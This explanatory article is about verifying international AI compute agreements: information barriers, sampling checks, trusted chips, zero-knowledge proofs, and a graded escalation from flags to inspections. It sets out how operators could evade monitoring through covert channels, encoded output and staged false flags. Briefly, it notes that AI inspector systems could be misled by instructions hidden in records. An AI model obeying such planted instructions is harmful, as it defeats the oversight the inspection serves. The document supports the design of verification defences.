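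*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that also defends against the operator. An operator could hide a message in the technical fields of any data packet, such as port numbers, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random values that the two sides generate together, much as in the earlier scheme for adding noise to totals.

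Cankaya also recommends checking the sealed computers against one another, using at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one each from the operator, the inspector and a third party. All three receive the same records, and an answer leaves only if their results match. A party that rigs its own cluster therefore can't clear a violation or add a secret to the answer. It can still force a mismatch, which could pass it one bit of information each time, so the two sides would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerate.

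Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI servers, which are too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Each side would therefore control its server with a much simpler device. The device would give the server the question but not the operator's recorded answer, then compare the two answers itself. A compromised server couldn't fake a match because it would never receive the recorded answer.

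The simple device can also refuse to run any checking program that both sides haven't signed. Without this rule, an inspector could uncover the secrets by running one new program after another, just as a rival could by repeatedly moving a threshold.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, the physical protection around the equipment, and the parts that force data to flow one way. They can examine the optical parts under a microscope or take some to a laboratory without warning.

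### What 3,000 clean checks show

The inspector can check only a tiny fraction of the records, but the number of checks it needs doesn't depend on how many records there are. If a share p of the records contains a violation, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the violating share p is 0.1%, each check has a 99.9% chance of picking a compliant record. The chance that 3,000 checks all do so is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if all 3,000 come back clean, the inspector can rule out a violating share above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. The same 3,000 checks are enough at that scale, but 0.1% of those requests would still be 17 million a day.

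The table applies the formula to a site of 100,000 chips, assuming that a given share of the records represents the same share of the computing.

| Clean checks | Violating share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chips this represents | Time for these chips to finish a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 79 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 790 years |

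Sampling is thus very effective against a large training run that appears in the records, but much less effective against small forbidden uses, such as the influence campaign described earlier, which needed only ten chips. Repeated checks improve the odds over time. At 3,000 checks a day, an inspector who could recognize such a campaign would have a 95% chance of finding it within ten days.

The assumption about shares matters because of how the inspector draws the sample. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 10% of a site's computing but appears in the operator's list as one job among 10 million. If every job has the same chance of selection, an inspector who makes 3,000 checks has a 0.03% chance of picking it. If the chance is proportional to computing time, 50 checks give the inspector a 99.5% chance of picking it.

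The formula also assumes that a check always catches a violating record. If checks miss half of the violating records, 3,000 clean checks rule out only a violating share above 0.2%. Checks can also fail innocent records. If this happens to one innocent record in 10,000, an honest site has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

### Violations that sampling misses

Sampling can check only what the taps recorded. An operator could secretly train a model on the isolated chips and leave it there. The gateway that Cankaya and Kryś's team designed is meant to stop the results from getting out, but it would not directly prevent the training. A large model can take up a terabyte, which makes it hard to smuggle out. Cankaya thinks it realistic to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or changes in the power supply, below roughly 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a terabyte would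 take about 250 years to send, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. A hidden model could still be useful if it only had to send back short answers.

An operator could hide much more data in permitted output than in faked hardware failures, which would carry only about 1,000 bits a day at the normal failure rate. If reruns don't match exactly, the inspector has to accept small differences, and the operator can encode a message by choosing among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip busy and the operator in full control of the output. Exact reruns would remove most of this channel.

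*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes this leftover capacity the main quantity to measure. The better a permitted computation predicts each token leaving the site, the less hidden data the token can carry. The inspector gets an upper limit on smuggled data instead of a verdict on each job.

To find hidden work directly, the inspector needs a separate account of what the chips were doing, such as the energy totals discussed earlier. Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional addition. The inspector's device fills a server's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it on a strict deadline. A server that had replaced some of the data with a hidden model couldn't answer in time unless it could quickly fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their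 disks hours.

The checking software may not recognize some violations that appear in the records. It can distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one, but deciding whether a text is part of a fraud takes judgment. Cankaya proposes using AI systems as inspectors for such questions. An operator might be able to mislead these systems with instructions hidden in the records.

### Whom each side has to trust

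Other designs need less equipment than Cankaya's, but they require trust in different people and things.

| Approach | The host state has to trust | The inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's paired devices | Its own devices, the optical parts and the seal around the checking computers | Its own devices, the optical parts and the isolation of the whole site |
| Protected areas in commercial chips | The chipmaker | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to an operator who can open it |
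| Guarantee processors | The processor to leak nothing | The processor and its enclosure to resist tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and its own software | The mathematics, its own software and the completeness of the records |
| Jointly verified data center | The joint checks of the building and equipment | The same joint checks |

Many commercial processors already have protected areas, known as trusted execution environments. The chip encrypts or isolates the data in them so that the operator can't read it. It also signs a report on the software it has loaded, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. An inspector could use these reports to confirm that a server had started an approved program. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already design AI services around this technology to protect users' privacy, so companies have commercial reasons to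 improve it.

A rival state would be a much more dangerous opponent than a dishonest cloud company. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could forge reports without having a chip. The operator has the chips in its building and may be able to extract their secrets. A genuine report on one program also doesn't rule out a second program on the same chip. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a site with 10,000 chips could do 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips about 30 years.

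The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions as typically unsuitable for training or running frontier models at scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that protected areas on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them.

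*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI hardware, inside a secure enclosure. The processor could, for example, count FLOP across many chips, so the inspector wouldn't have to estimate the number from energy use. But both sides would have to trust the same processor.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** would replace the sealed computers with mathematics. Without revealing the model's weights, the operator's computer produces a proof that a particular model turned a given input into a given output. The inspector checks the proof on its own computer.

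The main obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce proofs. Cankaya's appendix uses figures from zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. One chip could produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 3,000 proofs a day would take 28 chips, or 0.014% of a fleet of 200,000. With 100 chips, a day with no violations found would rule out a violating share above 0.028%.

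Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to need only ten times as much compute, because the compute zkLLM needed grew roughly with the square root of model size. This extrapolates far beyond the models in the zkLLM tests. If compute grew in proportion to model size, 3,000 daily proofs would take about 2,800 chips, or 1.4% of the fleet.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it used a faster chip. Sable doesn't yet keep the model secret, but FlashProve, another 2026 system, does, with a similar proving time. At FlashProve's rate, 3,000 proofs a day for a model with 200 billion active parameters would keep about four H100s busy, if each proof covered 1,024 tokens and proving time grew in proportion to model size. In a later update, Cankaya acknowledges having underestimated how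 soon such proofs could be practical, and expects them to help eliminate the sealed environment.

A proof shows that one declared calculation is correct, but the inspector would still need taps or some other complete record to check that the chips did nothing else. Standard proof systems also reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers, which a host state may want to keep secret. Proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long they take by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results, rather than by measuring a complete training run.

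Harack and colleagues discuss confidential computing that both sides can verify, including in a data center they check together. If operators sent their records to one such data center for checking, the two sides would have fewer sealed environments to guard. But encrypted secrets would have to leave their original sites, a drawback Cankaya also notes for any shared facility. A single rigged component could then expose records from all those sites.

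### The case against trusting any chip

The most serious objection to all these designs is that rival states can't verify complex electronics. According to Cankaya, nuclear experts have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any component. Even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and others, which found that no single method of checking chip design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable opponent.

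This is a strong argument against protected areas and guarantee processors, because both sides would depend on the same chip. Cankaya accepts the objection and recommends that researchers give much lower priority to chips that two rivals could both trust. In the paired design, each side runs its own device and compares the outputs. To hide a violation, a host state would have to compromise both its own device and the inspector's, and make the inspector's device produce believable results. Aircraft and spacecraft already use computers that check one another, though mainly to catch faults, not sabotage.

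Comparing outputs solves the problem of the chips, but it reveals only what passes through the monitored fibers, so data could still leave the building by other routes. The inspector's device in the sealed environment handles model weights and customers' data, so even a few bits escaping by radio or through a power cable could matter. The host state can guard that environment very closely because it may be no larger than three server racks. The inspector can tolerate a small amount of leakage, but it has to keep hidden transmitters out of an entire data center that its rival controls.

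The devices also have to be truly different, because one hidden flaw could defeat them all if both sides used parts from the same supplier. Cankaya adds that an attacker could build a copy of the installation and practice on it in secret. The attack would still have to get past every layer of protection at once.

### What engineers had tested by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had tested many of the parts separately, but none of the projects described here had tested a complete barrier in a data center.

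Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packets at 100 billion bits a second, but their design assumes that one party trusts the switch. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that doesn't need that assumption, but it exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than the Rice switch. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months.

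Exact reruns have worked on a small scale. Cankaya reproduced in software the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that also handles reruns that don't match. The company Amodo Design has begun experiments on wiping memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a challenge sent over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

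Commercial protected areas and zero-knowledge proofs of inference are further along, since both run on real AI chips. But neither accounts for everything a site does, and that accounting is the least tested part of the barrier. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic entering and leaving an AI data center as an open question. Besides users' questions and answers, the cables carry maintenance sessions, file transfers and messages that coordinate the servers. The operator would have to explain nearly all the outgoing data, because any unexplained part could be used to hide results.

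Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server. This setup would test the electronics but would not show whether guards and sensors could keep any other signal from leaving a building with 100,000 chips.

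## What should happen after a flag?

Even a perfect information barrier gives the inspector only a short answer, and a "yes" can have several causes. The operator may be training a forbidden model, a meter may have failed, or the site may be running a permitted job that resembles training or comes close to the limit. If the agreement provides for nothing beyond the flag, the inspector can only ignore it or accuse the host state of cheating. A system that reveals very little in normal times therefore depends on what the inspector may ask for in a dispute.

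### Five steps from a flag to a visit

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a shutdown of the suspected chips. A compute agreement could turn these into a fixed sequence with deadlines. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has declared only inference, but its device detects the rhythm of training and sends a flag.

1. **Automatic recheck (one hour).** The device repeats the test and compares its meter with a second one. The host state gives up almost nothing, because the only new information is another yes or no. The inspector learns whether a passing equipment fault caused the flag. An innocent job with a training-like rhythm would fail the recheck too.
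2. **Explanation (two days).** The operator describes what the chips were doing, for example that 30,000 of them spent nine hours processing one customer's document archive in regular batches. The host state gives up one fact about one customer's demand. The inspector gets a statement specific enough to test.
3. **Finer total (one day).** The operator releases hourly totals for the day of the flag and the days before and after. A rival sees 72 figures instead of a full year's. The inspector can check whether the load started and stopped when the operator said it did, but not what the load was.
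4. **Committed records (four days).** The operator feeds the records for the disputed hours into sealed computers, which compare them with the earlier commitments and rerun a sample. The inspector gets its first evidence of what the chips computed. The host state releases only a few more yes/no answers, but it has to expose secret records to equipment that it doesn't fully trust.
5. **Visit under managed access (one week).** Inspectors enter the building, while the host state keeps anything irrelevant to the dispute out of sight. They can look for unmonitored cables, test the meters and count the chips in racks they pick at random. A rival may learn the building's layout and weak points.

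The deadlines add up to about two weeks. If the flag came a week into a 29-day training run, the inspector would have its answer by day 21, when other states could still stop the run.

Managed access would need different rules in a data center than in a chemical plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. In a data center, the inspectors have come to examine the computers themselves, and switching off a chip erases its working memory. The operator might have to keep the disputed chips running and cover only the screens that show customers' data.

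The two sides can also adjust how much the sealed computers release. Baker and colleagues note that a test can output as little as one bit, while a large model's weights may take terabytes to encode. A kilobyte of diagnostic detail could not leak such a model, though it might leak an algorithm or a little customer data. They also suggest letting more people see the records, starting with the operator's own employees. The host state would lose little, since many of them already know the secrets, but the employees may want to protect their employer.

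In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspector demand that the operator switch off suspected clusters during the investigation. A week's pause at the example site would cost about $34 million at their assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100. A rival could therefore do economic damage by raising false suspicions.

### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

Opening the records helps only if the operator committed to them before the flag. Otherwise the operator could wait for the inspector's question and write records to fit it.

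The operator should commit to each hour's figure separately, so that it can reveal three disputed hours without revealing the rest of the year. A commitment to a simple figure such as "71%" also needs a secret random number mixed in. Without one, a rival could compute the commitment for every whole percentage and see which one matches.

The operator has to keep records long enough to cover the violation, the delay before the flag and the dispute. The most effective disguise against the rhythm detector stretched a 29-day run to 56 days. Adding two weeks for the dispute gives 70 days, so 90 days would be a reasonable minimum. After a flag, the operator would keep everything relevant until the dispute was over.

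Baker and colleagues suggest that keeping records for a few days might be enough when no discrepancy appears. That seems too short for slow tests such as CUSUM, which takes about three weeks on average to flag 2,000 excess chips. By then, most of the evidence would be gone. Cankaya's plan to recheck old records with better software would require the operator to keep them for years.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds only on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing it, and at their prices a year would add roughly 0.2%. The sensitivity of the data is a larger problem, and some AI companies offer customers a guarantee that they will not keep any. Large customers could store their own records and submit them on request. The agreement could also exempt small customers, but they might not notice if the operator served them a somewhat smaller model than it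 declared and used the freed computing for something else.

### Telling faults from cheating

Cankaya describes an "attribution problem" in which a rerun fails to match the record, but the inspector can't tell from this alone whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If the inspector readily accepts malfunction as an explanation, cheaters always have an excuse and the risk of detection no longer deters them. But treating every fault as cheating leads to false accusations that will quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger.

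Under the proposed remedy, the two sides test the system before it goes into service to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They also agree on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information, which always ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice. Cankaya leaves open what the investigation would involve, since that is partly a political question.

A second rerun on different hardware can narrow down the cause. If it matches the record, the fault was in the first rerun. If both reruns disagree with the record in the same way, either something went wrong in the original work or the record is false.

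Known fault rates also help to test an operator's excuse for a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, the higher of which found up to about 30 errors per billion device-hours. If the inspector checked 3,000 records a day and each took one chip-minute to produce, a year of checks would cover about 18,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the chance that any of those records contained such an error would be about 1 in 1,800. An operator that blamed cosmic rays for three mismatches in a year would almost certainly be wrong, although the cause could still be an innocent software bug. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, so the two sides would need new measurements on AI chips.

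### A cap on unexplained faults

Some disputes will probably end without anyone finding a clear cause. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults, above which suspicion is justified.

Suppose an honest site averages three unexplained faults a year, and the faults occur independently. With a cap of ten a year and 500 honest sites, one site would exceed the cap about every seven years. But a cheater could use the whole allowance. If each fault disabled the meters for a day, ten faults at a site with 100,000 chips would hide a third of a 10^26 run. The agreement should therefore also cap unmonitored chip-hours. With a limit of 3.5 million a year, a cheater could hide only a twentieth of such a run.

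The cap also protects the host state, because it limits how much a rigged checking device can leak by forcing mismatches. Cankaya counts one bit per mismatch, but the timing can carry more. If the device could choose which of 3,000 daily checks to disrupt, ten forced mismatches in a year could encode about 180 bits, enough for a common 128-bit encryption key. Releasing a single combined result each day would cut this to about 63 bits.

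When a site exceeds the cap, the inspector should be able to move to the next step without further argument, even though the site may not have cheated. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without them, an operator could split a serious violation into a series of small ones, each too unclear to punish.

### The dispute over three inspections or seven

The last step is a visit, which raises the question of how many visits the host state must accept. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some signals would need an on-site inspection. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

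Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than technical experts' figures, since inspections offered opportunities for spying as well as assurance. The history of the two figures fits this view. The Soviet Union had made the same offer from 1959 to 1961, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The history site Realtime1960s reports that President Kennedy replied to the latest offer in December 1962 by saying 8 or 10 inspections were necessary, so the American demand fell within weeks. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

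For computing, the right number of visits depends on how many flags the earlier steps leave unresolved. Suppose 20 flags a year remain, one of them from a real violation, and the inspector can't tell which. Three visits would have a 15% chance of including the guilty site, and seven would have a 35% chance. If a cheater gains nothing when caught, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be more than 5.7 times the gain from getting away with it with three visits, or 1.9 times with seven. If only four flags remained, three visits would have a 75% chance of including the guilty site. By leaving fewer flags unresolved, better records could make it much easier to agree on a number of visits.

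Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access. In his example of an AI agreement, a jointly run secretariat requests managed access when the evidence suggests a violation. The parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

### Inspections that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention backs up reported numbers with challenge inspections. Any member may request one of these short-notice visits to a place in another member state where it suspects a violation. The accused state can't simply refuse, as The National (2026) explains. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

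Yet by July 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, which carries out the convention, instead ran ad hoc missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) examines why the United States and its allies launched an airstrike on Syria without requesting a challenge inspection.

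In the latest test, the United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Mauritania's Permanent Mission to the OPCW took a milder route in June 2025, asking the Executive Council to help clarify the situation (*Note Verbale*, 2025). Sudan set up its own committee, which reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence. The United States responded by calling for "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW.

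On November 23, 2026, the head of the OPCW said that some states had asked for explanations and that the organization had offered Sudan technical help, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a request for a challenge inspection. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the Executive Council was still examining the allegations a week later. Sudan has a seat on the council until May 2027. An AI developer could have completed 18 consecutive 29-day training runs in the nearly 18 months since Mauritania's request.

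The right to inspect may have deterred some violations without anyone using it, but states are clearly reluctant to invoke it. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The OPCW's own explanation is that the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind.

OPCW (2025) also stresses that only member states, not its staff, can start an investigation. A compute agreement could avoid this obstacle by making every step before the visit start automatically. The operator would then have to explain a flag and open its records without a government having to accuse it first. The parties could also settle practical details early, such as where inspectors enter each country. By May 2025, 51 members of the chemical convention still had not named a point of entry.

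### Flags triggered on purpose

Automatic steps after a flag give a rival a reason to cause false flags. It could rig its own device, though comparing paired devices should expose that. It could also pose as a customer and send inference requests in the regular pulses that the rhythm detector misclassified as training. A rival could buy enough inference through a front company to make 50,000 chips pulse for a day. At $2 per chip-hour this would cost about $2.4 million, which is little for a state to spend to see inside another state's largest data center.

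A graded response limits what the rival gains from this. The operator's records would show that the pulses came from one customer's requests, which should end the dispute without a visit. The rival would have learned only three days of hourly totals.

An operator could also abuse flags by running innocent jobs that trigger them until the inspector stopped taking them seriously or had used up its yearly visits, and then starting a forbidden run. To prevent this, the agreement could limit how often an operator may give the same explanation. For instance, after the third flag from pulsed requests, the operator would have to spread such requests out or declare them beforehand.

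Under the chemical convention, the Executive Council may reject an inspection request as frivolous, and if a request was abusive, it considers whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. A compute agreement could charge the inspector's side for visits that find nothing. But a high charge would discourage justified requests, and states have been reluctant to request any inspections under the chemical convention.
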